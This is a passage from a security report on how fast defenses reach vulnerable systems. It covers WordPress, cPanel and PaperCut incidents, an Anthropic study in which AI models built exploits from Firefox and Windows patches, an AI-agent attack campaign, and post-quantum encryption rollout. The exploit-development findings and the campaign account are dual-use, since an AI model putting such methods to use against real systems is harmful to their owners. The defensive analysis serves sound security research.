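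Wiz's figures suggest that organizations fixed the copies exposed to the internet first. Three in five organizations with a vulnerable copy open to the internet had fixed the problem within a day, but only one in six of those with a vulnerable copy anywhere had fixed all of them. As in Verizon's figures, an organization with even one unfixed copy counts as unfixed, so the share of individual sites that had updated was probably higher.

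The Censys figure is much less encouraging and implies a surprisingly slow rollout for a forced update. At most 46% of the sites in its count can have updated in three days, even if all of them were running an affected version on July 17. The true share would be lower, because some sites outside the affected range were running old versions that never had the flaw.

However, only about 25% of the 62.8 million WordPress sites that Censys found show a version number, and the others may have more careful owners. If all the sites without a visible version number were safe, about 14% of WordPress sites were still vulnerable on July 20. If they were vulnerable at the same rate as the rest, the share was 54%, or some 34 million sites. Some of the scan results may also have been a few days old, which would make updating look slower than it was.

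None of these counts was taken at one week, so the share of sites updated by July 24 is uncertain. An ordinary release gives some idea of how quickly WordPress sites can update. According to *WP23* (2026), 46% of all WordPress sites were running version 7.0 seven days after its release in May, and *Protect The Shire* put the share at over 50% within two weeks. In the formula for endpoint defenses, those numbers fit a ceiling of about 50% and a half-life of about two days, compared with 15.5 days for the machines in Qualys' records. Two measurements can't establish a curve, but they suggest that most sites that update automatically do so within days, and that the rest take much longer. The ceiling should be higher for a security fix, because WordPress installs small releases such as 7.0.2 by default, while many owners prefer to decide for themselves whether to install a new major version.

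Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) says that about 18% of the affected sites checked were still unpatched in mid-August, citing a dashboard from Defiant, the company behind Wordfence. The article gets the date of the patch wrong, so the number deserves little weight. The 5% from Canadian Web Hosting is better evidence because its staff read the version from the files on disk. However, the figure covers only one company's servers, and its denominator includes copies too old to have the flaw.

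### The sites that updates missed

Some owners had good reasons to turn automatic updates off. InstaWP hosts test sites, where developers keep a particular version of WordPress to reproduce a bug or finish work for a client. Most of its sites were running affected versions, but *Inside Our wp2shell Response* (Singhal, 2026) explains that the company didn't force the update because a new version could have broken that work. InstaWP instead wrote a filter rule for its own servers. It couldn't use the filter at the edge of its network, where it lets this type of request through unchecked to avoid blocking legitimate programs.

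InstaWP then found that the rule only partly covered some of its older servers, and it had to add the rule site by site. Attackers broke into a few sites before the rule reached them. A host can act for all its customers at once only if its servers are set up alike, and after several years of growth they often aren't.

In other cases the hosting arrangement prevented the update. The University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned that two of the university's hosting environments would not update automatically. A department with a site there had to update it manually, and might not have known that. UT Austin RSOC describes the same problem across higher education, where a lab or conference site may still be on a server that nobody has listed, years after the person who built the site graduated.

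In their search, Canadian Web Hosting's staff found copies of WordPress in trash folders, in old backups from redesigns and in archives that someone had unpacked inside a live account. Suspended accounts were a particular problem because suspending a customer also disables the database login, which the normal updater needs to run. Other copies pointed to databases that someone had deleted years earlier. Those sites no longer worked, but in some cases their files were still reachable from the web.

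Where the site worked, the company's staff ran the normal update. Where the database was missing or unsafe to touch, they replaced only the program files and stayed within the same release series, because a newer series might have required changes to the database. A few copies needed manual work. The staff backed up each copy first and compared live sites before and after the update to check that nothing had broken. The last 5% therefore took far more work per site than the other 95%, most of which needed none.

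Sites that nobody had updated for three years were safe from wp2shell, though not from the many older flaws they still had. The full attack worked only on versions released since December 2025, and versions before 6.8 had neither flaw. Wp2shell was a fairly easy test for automatic updates, because most of the affected sites had received an update within the previous eight months. Automatic updates would have left many more sites unprotected against a flaw dating from 2015.

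Even so, Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts but no surge in hacked sites or requests for help, which usually follows a flaw this serious. The company credits the early discovery, the hosts' filters and the forced updates. In *Important Security Update* (2026), WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg says that network defenses protected the vast majority of sites before the updates went out, but he gives no numbers. Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts on sites that were still unpatched, and those requests had already passed through any network filter in front of the sites, so the network protection was incomplete.

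wp2shell is better evidence for central defenses than PHP2Shell, which was hard to exploit. With wp2shell, anyone could download a working exploit within a day or so, and a great many people evidently did. Attackers did succeed in places. Wiz saw several groups break into sites and install hidden backdoors, which an update does not remove. But if millions of sites had been open to an attack this easy, Wordfence's support staff would probably have noticed.

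### Firefox and the gap before a release

WordPress published its corrected code 90 minutes before the release, but browser makers often publish theirs weeks before. Firefox is open source, so its developers add each fix to a public repository before it is tested and released in the next scheduled version. Until that release, attackers can study the fix, but ordinary users can't install it.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested what AI models could do with that gap. They took 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Fifteen had shipped in Firefox 148 and three in Firefox 149. The median gap before release was 19 days.

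Each model worked on an isolated Linux system without internet access. It received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the flaw because it would have shown how to trigger the flaw. The model first had to write a file that crashed the old engine but not the new one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach.

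Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered the crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, built two. Firefox 148, which fixed the flaw used in Mythos Preview's first exploit, came out 18 days after the patch. Users received the fix later still, once their browsers had downloaded the new version and restarted.

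The one-hour exploit is only part of an attack on a Firefox user. The researchers tested the JavaScript engine alone. In the full browser, the engine runs inside a sandbox, a barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer, and an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape it. The researchers also gave the model the right change to study. A real attacker would have to pick out the security fixes from the other changes in the repository, probably without Mozilla's severity rating. Each reported time adds together a model's fastest attempts at the two stages, out of three tries at each.

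These limits matter less because the gap before the release is so long. Even if picking out the fix, escaping the sandbox and preparing the attack took another week, the attacker would still have had about 11 days left. Firefox is also one of the better cases, because it updates itself and Mozilla can ship an urgent fix outside the schedule.

Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, this cuts its average wait for a release from about 15 days to 3.5, not counting any time for testing. That is still days for a job that took the model hours. Google has shipped weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, but the number of fixes grew sharply in 2026. *Protect The Shire* mentions a single Chrome release with 429 of them.

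Mozilla could close the gap almost completely by keeping security fixes private until the day of release, much as WordPress did. But fewer people would then review and test the code, which makes a faulty update more likely. Holding back a fix for one emergency release is also much easier than holding back hundreds in a program that many developers change every day.

### Windows, Apple and Android

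Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so attackers usually can't study a fix until users can install it. For most flaws, Microsoft releases the patch and a short description of the flaw together on the second Tuesday of the month. Attackers can then study the fix while it is still rolling out.

Xiao and colleagues ran a second experiment on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had to compare compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. Mythos Preview still used eight of the flaws to take full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. All 21 flaws give more power to someone who already has an ordinary account on the computer, so an attacker would first need another way in.

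For comparison, the researchers used Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's enrolled devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. By the researchers' estimate, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the patch. Microsoft can shorten this timeline by releasing urgent fixes outside the monthly schedule, and some of its patches take effect without a restart.

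The experiment also casts doubt on using Microsoft's exploitability ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to attract exploits. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. An organization that delays patching flaws rated unlikely to be exploited is relying on an estimate of what human attackers can do.

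Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it can release one update for every supported phone on the same day. For most Android phones, Google publishes the fix, but the manufacturer has to adapt it to each model, and a mobile operator may also test it before customers get it. Google updates some parts of Android directly, but other parts still depend on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a phone, the owner can do little except buy a new one.

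### Early AI access for keystone defenders

Delivering updates faster helps only after someone has found the flaw. In 2025, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that AI developers give defenders a head start by controlling who can use models that are good at hacking. They say in Lawfare that they coined the term "differential access" for this.

Under the proposal, a developer would promote low-risk models to as many defenders as possible, vet the users of riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. The level of access depends on what the model can do, how securely a defender can handle it, and how many other people rely on that defender. Keystone defenders can handle models securely and have many people relying on them. In one suggested scheme, a small group of them would use new models to remove flaws from their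 software and improve their threat detection.

The main argument for the proposal is that withholding a model from everyone doesn't keep its abilities from attackers for long. They can steal a model, train one or wait for a freely available model to catch up. If defenders have to wait as well, they can't use the model to prepare in the meantime. The risk of giving defenders access is that each additional user is another possible source of leaks, which is why the strictest level admits so few.

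Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026, is close to the strictest level. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations but not to the public. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* counts 12 large technology companies among the launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organizations.

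Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model.

Open-source software was patched more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. This count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with the reports.

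Little had improved by late summer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings by then, and about a tenth had reached a maintainer. In the ledger, 202 were marked as fixed, compared with 421 on Anthropic's own dashboard, and even the higher number is only 1.6% of the findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

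Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He calls the project a fantastic publicity move, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. Some secrecy is unavoidable while the flaws remain unpatched, but it means outsiders have to take the largest numbers on trust. The Firefox fixes are more convincing than the total of 10,000 because they shipped in a browser that people use.

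Large companies can patch their own code as soon as they understand the flaw. A volunteer who maintains a small library has to read the report, decide whether it is right, write the fix and find time for all of it. Money and help with sorting reports would probably help that person more than access to a better model. An article in Lawfare makes the related criticism that neither Anthropic's program nor a similar one from OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into working defenses at the organizations that need them most. IAPS adds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved than the technology companies.

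The head start is also short. wp2shell became public just over three months after Glasswing began, and Kues had found it with another company's model for the price of a meal. Searchlight Cyber warns that criminals could use the same method. An early scan can also miss flaws, as the PHP Foundation's did.

Even when a flaw is found and fixed early, the fix still has to reach users. That happens quickly for Mozilla's 271 fixes but takes longer for code built into devices. One of the open-source flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity, and so set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but a device with its own built-in copy of wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its manufacturer releases an update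 with the corrected library and the device installs it.

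## cPanel and PaperCut, 2026: when each server's owner has to act

WordPress could install the wp2shell fix on most sites itself, but many organizations also run programs that only they can update. PaperCut NG and MF, which schools and offices use to track and charge for printing, usually run on the organization's own server. In late August 2026, attackers began using two flaws that together let them take over such a server without a password. In April, a similar flaw in cPanel, a control panel for managing web servers, had put far more machines at risk, but some hosting companies could shut attackers out on their customers' behalf.

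### The PaperCut campaign

Attackers had broken into some PaperCut servers before the company published its warning on August 27. PaperCut reproduced the problem using information from a university customer's security team, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026).

Four days later, another attack began. GreyNoise's *AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) reconstructs it from a server that the security company had been tracking since July. The operator, probably a Russian speaker, set up an empty workspace at 14:45 UTC on August 31 and first broke into a real organization, in Australia, at 18:40, just under four hours later. In that time, the operator's AI tools compared the patched and unpatched software, built and tested an exploit, and drew up a list of targets.

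The main campaign started the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents, running on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, which GreyNoise matched to 395 organizations in 48 countries. Educational institutions ran 204 of the systems, or 46%, and the other victims included charities, churches and libraries. GreyNoise thinks this mix reflects who buys PaperCut, not a particular interest in schools.

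At that speed, owners could not wait for signs of an attack. They had to have the protection in place by September 1, five days after the warning. At the usual patching pace in Qualys' records, more than two-thirds of PaperCut servers would still have been unpatched when the agents arrived.

Once inside, the agents gained full administrator control of the network at only 12 organizations, although at one US high school this took seven minutes. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security measures still help. One of the agents' routes to full control, for example, depended on Windows flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched. But the operator had not followed up on every break-in, so the agents may not yet have tried to take full control of some of the other networks.

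Cloudflare's filter stopped the agents at one target, where the owner had put the print server behind Cloudflare's network. Owners commonly do this with public websites, but many probably never considered it for print servers, because those mostly serve people inside the building.

### Three patches in six days

PaperCut released an emergency patch on August 27 and a second on August 28, after researchers found ways around the first, according to SC Media's *PaperCut issues emergency patches for actively exploited critical vulnerability* (2026). The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability notice PaperCut Gitea Plesk* reports a third on September 1. A school technician who installed the first patch within hours, as most security advice recommends, still had to install two more.

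The emergency patches also covered only versions 24 to 26. AhnLab's *PaperCut Product Security Update Advisory* told owners of version 23 or earlier to upgrade to the latest version, which is a bigger job than applying a patch. Even on supported versions, PaperCut asked owners to read the release notes first and to check certain set-ups before and after upgrading, such as those that look up staff or student card numbers in a separate database. If that lookup fails, people may be unable to print, and the technician will hear about that sooner than about a break-in.

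PaperCut did offer a faster option. It urged owners to take their servers off the public internet at once and accept connections only from trusted addresses (Greig, 2026, *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks*). This resembled the website shutdowns during PHP2Shell but was much less disruptive, because people in the building could still print. It also didn't depend on the patch being correct. However, each owner still had to see the warning and know how to change the network's settings.

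### cPanel: hosts close the door

Anyone with administrator access to cPanel controls every website on the server, often hundreds of them. The flaw gave attackers that access without a password. webhosting.today (2026) reports that Rapid7 found about 1.5 million potentially vulnerable systems on the internet. It also reports that the hosting company KnownHost had seen attempts to exploit the flaw since February 23, 64 days before the public warning.

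In April, cPanel received two reports of a possible problem. It couldn't reproduce the first, but the second had more detail, and the company confirmed the flaw the same day. cPanel's own account, *CVE-2026-41940* (2026), gives the times of the later steps, converted here to UTC. The time of the public exploit comes from *Field Notes* (MacDonald, 2026), a defender's record of the attacks.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to the patch |
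|---|---|---|
| April 27, 15:47 | cPanel confirms the flaw | 29 h 32 min before |
| April 28, 17:08 | cPanel publishes a notice, which reaches mainly hosting companies | 4 h 11 min before |
| April 28, by 19:45 | Namecheap blocks access to cPanel | at least 1 h 34 min before |
| April 28, 21:19 | cPanel releases the patch | 0 |
| April 29, 19:46 | Researchers publish a working exploit | 22 h 27 min after |
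| April 29, 20:18 | cPanel emails all its direct customers and partners | 22 h 59 min after |
| April 30 | Cloudflare adds a filter rule | more than 26 h after |

Namecheap, a large hosting company, recorded its block in *[ONGOING] CRITICAL SECURITY VULNERABILITY WITH CPANEL/WHM, APRIL 28, 2026* (2026). Four other hosting companies, including KnownHost and InMotion Hosting, imposed the same block within hours of the notice, according to webhosting.today's *cPanel had an authentication bypass exploits were already in the wild* (2026).

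A server receives different kinds of traffic on different numbered ports, and cPanel's login pages have their own. A hosting company can block all outside connections to those ports at the edge of its network, which protects every server behind it without changes to any of them. The block did not affect ordinary web traffic, which uses other ports, but customers lost access to their control panels and webmail. KnownHost would not lift the block for individual servers, so its customers could not opt out.

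This gave the hosts time to install the patch. InMotion Hosting's *cPanel CVE-2026-41940 follow-up* (2026) describes blocking the ports while pushing the patch to every server that could accept it. Full deployment at the major hosts took six to seven hours, so they finished well before the exploit became public. Rapid7 strongly advised owners to patch instead of relying on such blocks. That advice makes sense for owners who can patch, but nobody could patch during the first four hours.

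Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) describes its April 30 filtering rule as an emergency release. The exploit had already been public for at least four hours, whereas in October Cloudflare's PHP rules were in force before the official fix. The PHP and WordPress teams had warned Cloudflare in advance, but no published timeline shows that cPanel did, which may explain the difference.

Many cPanel owners got less warning than the hosts. cPanel emailed all its customers about half an hour after the exploit appeared. Owners who relied on that email, and didn't follow the company's support pages or the trade press, got no warning before the exploit appeared.

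### The servers that hosts did not patch

Censys' *April 30 Advisory* (2026) counted about 1.1 million exposed cPanel hosts and found that nine companies held nearly half of them. It concludes that those companies largely determined how fast the internet was repaired.

Their coverage was probably lower than that share suggests, because hosting companies also rent out servers that customers manage themselves. KnownHost patched its managed customers' servers but told unmanaged customers to run the update command, as staff member KH-JonathanKW explains in *Resolved cPanel Zero Day Exploit*. Namecheap likewise asked the owners of "user-responsible" servers to update, in *Urgent Security Update for cPanel VPS/DS (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026). A network block covers these machines too, but only until the host lifts it.

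Attackers arrived in large numbers as soon as the exploit was public. Webhosting.today's *CVE-2026-41940 live cPanel authentication bypass active exploitation and what comes next* (2026) reports that on April 30 the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks internet attacks, saw at least 44,000 probably compromised cPanel addresses attacking its decoys. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* (2026) counted 15,448 cPanel hosts behaving maliciously on May 1, up from 146 the day before. It also found 7,135 cPanel hosts with files that ransomware had apparently encrypted and renamed. One victim had just rented a new server and hadn't put anything on it yet.

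In MacDonald's records, attackers tried servers that had defenses before the exploit was published, but got no further. The destructive attacks hit servers that still lacked those defenses. KnownHost found signs of attempted access on about 30 of its thousands of servers. In the cases its staff had reviewed, the intruder had only checked that the method worked. MacDonald and KnownHost were each describing their own defenses, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the timing of the attacks.

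Censys' breakdown by provider is consistent with this. DigitalOcean, which mainly rents out servers that customers run themselves, had 1,043 malicious cPanel hosts, while GoDaddy, the first company named in the list of nine, had 209. The gap is more likely to reflect how many customers had to patch for themselves than how common cPanel is at each provider, because DigitalOcean isn't on that list. However, the figures don't record who managed each server, and webhosting.today, which says the numbers follow where cPanel is most common, warns against blaming the providers.

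The number of addresses attacking Shadowserver's decoys fell from 44,000 to about 2,000 by May 4, probably because hosts were patching or disconnecting the servers. That didn't necessarily remove the attackers, since some had left backdoors designed to survive the patch and a change of passwords. Some had also deleted the backups stored on the same server. webhosting.today recommends rebuilding a compromised server from a backup made before the break-in, which meant days of work instead of a quick update for an owner who patched a day late.

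cPanel could also push updates to many servers itself. It built special versions for releases that it no longer supported, and about a week later it said that over 98% of servers worldwide were running an updated version. TechNadu's *Hackers Mass-Exploit Critical cPanel Vulnerability May Impact 550,000+ Potentially Vulnerable Servers*, however, cites a Shadowserver count of more than 550,000 servers still at risk. If cPanel is right, only about 22,000 to 30,000 servers remained, depending on the estimate of the total.

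cPanel's figure is probably closer for the servers it can reach. As with PHP, Censys couldn't reliably tell patched copies from unpatched ones by scanning, so Shadowserver's count could include hundreds of thousands of safe servers. cPanel has an obvious interest in a high number, though, and doesn't explain how it counted.

### Why some owners are always late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that much of the debate about whether AI helps hackers more than defenders is about the wrong organizations. It rests on the assumption that defenders respond to a growing threat by spending more, as Google does. What the paper calls trailing-edge organizations have old software, few security staff and slow procedures, and they often spend more only after an attack. A UK government survey cited in the paper found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying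 security updates within two weeks, and even two weeks would have been too slow for PaperCut.

Neglecting security could be a reasonable bet in the past because skilled attackers' time was scarce, and a small school district was rarely worth a week of it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make each additional attack cheaper and shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit. They also expect it to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of arrest.

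The PaperCut campaign a year later fits the argument. The operator didn't have to decide whether a particular library was worth the effort, because the agents could try every address on the list. But human decision-making still seems to have been a limit in this campaign. Breaking in took seconds, but someone had to decide what to do with 395 organizations, and GreyNoise attributes delays of several days in exploiting some victims to the operator's inaction.

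Owners also patch late when they don't know what software they run. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax received a government warning about a flaw in a toolkit for building web applications. Its staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers found it two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax's procedure relied on employees remembering which software each application used. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching, but the company hadn't fully adopted either.

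AI can help by searching a network for forgotten machines, checking which ones a new flaw affects and spotting suspicious traffic. Murphy and Stone accept these benefits but doubt they will reach trailing-edge organizations soon, because someone has to connect the tools to each organization's mix of systems and pay to run them. AI can also write patches faster, but that does little to shorten the delay when a patch already exists and nobody has installed it.

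The paper has five recommendations for organizations:

- Give one senior person the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, to override other priorities.
- Look at a supplier's security record before buying its software.
- Measure how long critical patches take to reach every affected machine, and set a target.
- Use AI tools to review the organization's own code, starting with anything open to the internet.
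- Keep a complete inventory of machines and software, preferably an automatic one.

For a school with a print server, the choice of supplier probably matters most. According to the paper, cloud software gets fixed faster because the supplier applies the patches. PaperCut sells both a cloud version and versions that customers run themselves. If a school moves to a supplier's servers, nobody there has to install three patches in a week, but the school gives up some control, and a flaw in those servers could expose every customer at once. An inventory would also help the technician find the server, but someone still has to be at work to patch it.

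Murphy and Stone think governments should make it more expensive for organizations to neglect security and cheaper to get help with it. They propose letting people whose data is stolen sue an organization that failed to meet a legal minimum standard of security, since much of the harm now falls on those people. They acknowledge that the threat of lawsuits may have little effect on small organizations, which may not even know about the risk, so they propose subsidized or free security audits and services for them. They also suggest public investment in defenses that don't need every organization to take part.

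Waiting until after an attack is a worse plan than it used to be. Security specialists are already scarce, so if thousands of organizations are attacked in the same year, they will all compete for the same people. Replacing old systems can then take years. Audits would suit schools better than lawsuits, because a school that pays damages has less money for a technician.

### Removing malware by court order

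An owner who misses a patch may well not notice a break-in either. In a few cases, courts have let police remove malware from private computers without asking the owners first. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese government used to control computers remotely, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

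The infected machines regularly contacted a server for instructions. The French security company Sekoia had taken over that server's internet address and found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police led an international operation to use it. The FBI tested the command to confirm that it didn't affect a computer's normal functions or collect its contents. The operation then sent the command to infected machines in the United States, without the owners having to do anything.

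The legal basis was nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can normally authorize searches only within the court's own district, but a 2016 amendment lets one judge authorize remote searches in hacking investigations when the damaged computers are in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, and the FBI did this through the owners' internet providers.

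The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the amendment. One objection is that the police enter computers belonging to victims rather than suspects, and the victims usually learn of it afterwards, so they can't argue against it in court. Another is that a command that was harmless in testing could still break an unusual machine, perhaps in a hospital or factory. A third is that courts used to approving narrow intrusions will approve broader ones. These objections seem weaker for PlugX than they would be for remote patching, because the PlugX command removed one known malicious program and changed nothing else.

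That restraint also limits the protection. In 2021, the FBI removed backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers under a similar warrant, but it didn't patch the flaws that had let the attackers in. The PlugX command didn't clean the USB drives through which that version spread, so an infected drive could reinfect a cleaned computer.

Court-ordered removal is also slow. Sekoia took over the server's address in September 2023, 11 months before the first US warrant. The PaperCut agents completed their whole campaign in two days. Court-ordered removal works best against a single malicious program that stays on many machines for years and receives its commands from one place. The cPanel attackers left several kinds of backdoor, so no single command could have removed them all.

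## Replacing encryption: fast in browsers, slow in devices and certificates

Whereas a patch corrects a mistake in one program, the move to post-quantum cryptography replaces the mathematics that nearly every program uses to communicate securely. The new methods are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. A few companies have already made half of this change for most people who browse the web, usually without their noticing. The other half, which has barely begun, involves the certificates that prove a website's identity, as well as company systems, payment terminals and factory equipment that only their owners can replace.

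AI made replacing encryption more urgent in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published a new attack on some of the replacement methods, though it is far from practical. Two days later, US officials urged a faster switch because AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in older methods still in use.

### How a browser and a server set up a secure connection

Before a secure page loads, the browser and the server agree on a secret key for encrypting everything they send. They do this over a connection that anyone might be watching.

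An example with small numbers shows how that is possible. The browser picks a secret number, 6, and computes 3⁶ = 729. It sends the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 15. The server picks its own secret number, 7, and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The browser raises 11 to the power 6, the server raises 15 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees the 15 and the 11 but neither secret number.

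With numbers this small, anyone can find the 6 by trial and error. Real connections mostly use X25519, which works with numbers of up to 77 digits and replaces powers with a similar operation on the points of an elliptic curve. No published method lets an ordinary computer reverse that operation in a useful time for numbers that large. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's 1994 algorithm, but nobody is known to have built one.

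The server also has to prove its identity. Otherwise, an attacker between the browser and the server could agree on a separate key with each and read everything they send. A company called a certificate authority therefore signs a certificate stating which public key belongs to the website, and the server signs each new connection with the matching private key. The usual signature methods, RSA and elliptic curves, are also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm.

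Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes key agreement and signatures as two separate migrations. The cipher that encrypts the page doesn't need replacing. NIST, the US standards agency, began a public competition for new methods in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures. Most deployment therefore had to wait eight years for the standards.

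### Key agreement: a few companies switch it on

Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement across its network in October 2022, but PPC Land reports that use grew only when browsers supported it. Chrome began using an early version by default on desktop in April 2024. Chrome, Edge and Firefox adopted the final standard that autumn, and Apple followed with iOS 26 in September 2025. Automatic updates delivered the change, so visitors didn't have to choose anything.

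The table shows the share of human traffic to Cloudflare that uses the new method. The first figure is from InfoQ (2025) and the second is from Cloudflare's 2025 review. The later ones are from Cloudflare (2026), Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

| Date | Share of human traffic protected |
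|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 29% |
| Late October 2025 | Just over 50% |
| April 2026 | Over 65% |
| Late September 2026 | About 70% |
| Early December 2026 | 73% |

Even this half took three years after Cloudflare's first switch to reach a majority of its human traffic. The share rose fastest in the months after iOS 26 came out, probably because of that release. Since April 2026, the unprotected share has fallen from about 35% to 27%, and at that rate it halves about every 21 months. The remaining users presumably have old phones or browsers that no longer update.

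Coverage is lower for automated traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found, in Cloudflare's data, that 57% of all requests were protected in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier. Bots made 35% of those requests. If about 70% of human requests were protected, only about a third of bot requests were. Many bots are scripts and programs that browser makers can't update.

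Nearly all the protected connections use a hybrid key exchange that combines X25519 with ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both to recover the key, so a flaw in ML-KEM leaves the connection no weaker than before.

### Websites that are not behind a large network

Both ends of a connection have to support the new encryption method. If the server doesn't, a new browser normally falls back to the old method. The page loads as usual, so neither the visitor nor the website's owner is likely to notice.

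Cloudflare can upgrade its own end for every customer, but it often fetches the page over a second connection to the customer's own server, called the origin. In September 2026, only about 15% of its customers' origins supported the hybrid method. Someone able to watch the connection to any of the others could still record traffic protected only by the older encryption.

The 70% and 15% figures are not directly comparable, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains. The 70% is a share of requests, so busy sites count for more, while the 15% counts each server once. If the busiest sites upgraded first, the new method could protect far more than 15% of the requests that reach origins. The 15% is still a fair measure of how many server owners have upgraded.

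A website outside these networks has only one connection, straight to its own server, which its owner or hosting company has to upgrade. The 15% figure probably applies roughly to these sites too, since they run much the same software. OpenSSL, the encryption library on many web servers, added ML-KEM only in April 2025. As with PHP, Linux distributors often back-port security fixes but not new features, so a server can have every security fix and still lack ML-KEM.

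A hosting company could change this for thousands of sites at once, as the large hosts did with the PHP patches. For all other sites, even the easy half of the migration is an endpoint defense, because each site has to make the change separately.

### Certificates are harder to replace

Almost no ordinary website visits use a post-quantum certificate yet. The 73% of human connections that use the new key agreement still rely on the old signatures to prove who the server is.

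One obstacle is signature size. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A typical connection involves about five signatures, including those in the certificates and one on the connection itself. Replacing all five would increase the total from about 320 bytes to about 12,100, which would slow the start of every new connection.

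Cloudflare and Chrome have tested a design called Merkle Tree Certificates, which avoids most of this. The certificate authority puts many websites' records in a shared log and computes a short fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains, and signs that one. To prove that its record is among a million others, a website needs about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The browser gets the large signatures on the log separately and reuses them for many sites. The server still has to sign each new connection.

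Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates for free by the end of March 2027. It needs Chrome's approval before Chrome will trust them, and other browsers will have to add support. So web certificates have chokepoints too, but several organizations have to act.

A website that adds a new certificate is still vulnerable while browsers accept the old kind, because an attacker who can break the old signatures can forge an old-style certificate for the site. Upgrading key agreement, by contrast, protects a server's next compatible connection even if other servers haven't upgraded.

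Turning off the old certificates would lock out people with old browsers. Cloudflare suggests letting a website tell newer browsers to refuse old-style certificates for that site, which would protect some visitors sooner. After an organization turns off the old methods, it also has to change any passwords and access keys those methods may have exposed. In April, Cloudflare expected all this to take "years, not months."

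### Company systems, payment terminals and factory equipment

Companies also use signatures to log staff in, connect their offices and check that software comes from the right publisher. Each program may depend on others, so a company can't turn off the old method until every supplier and partner has stopped using it.

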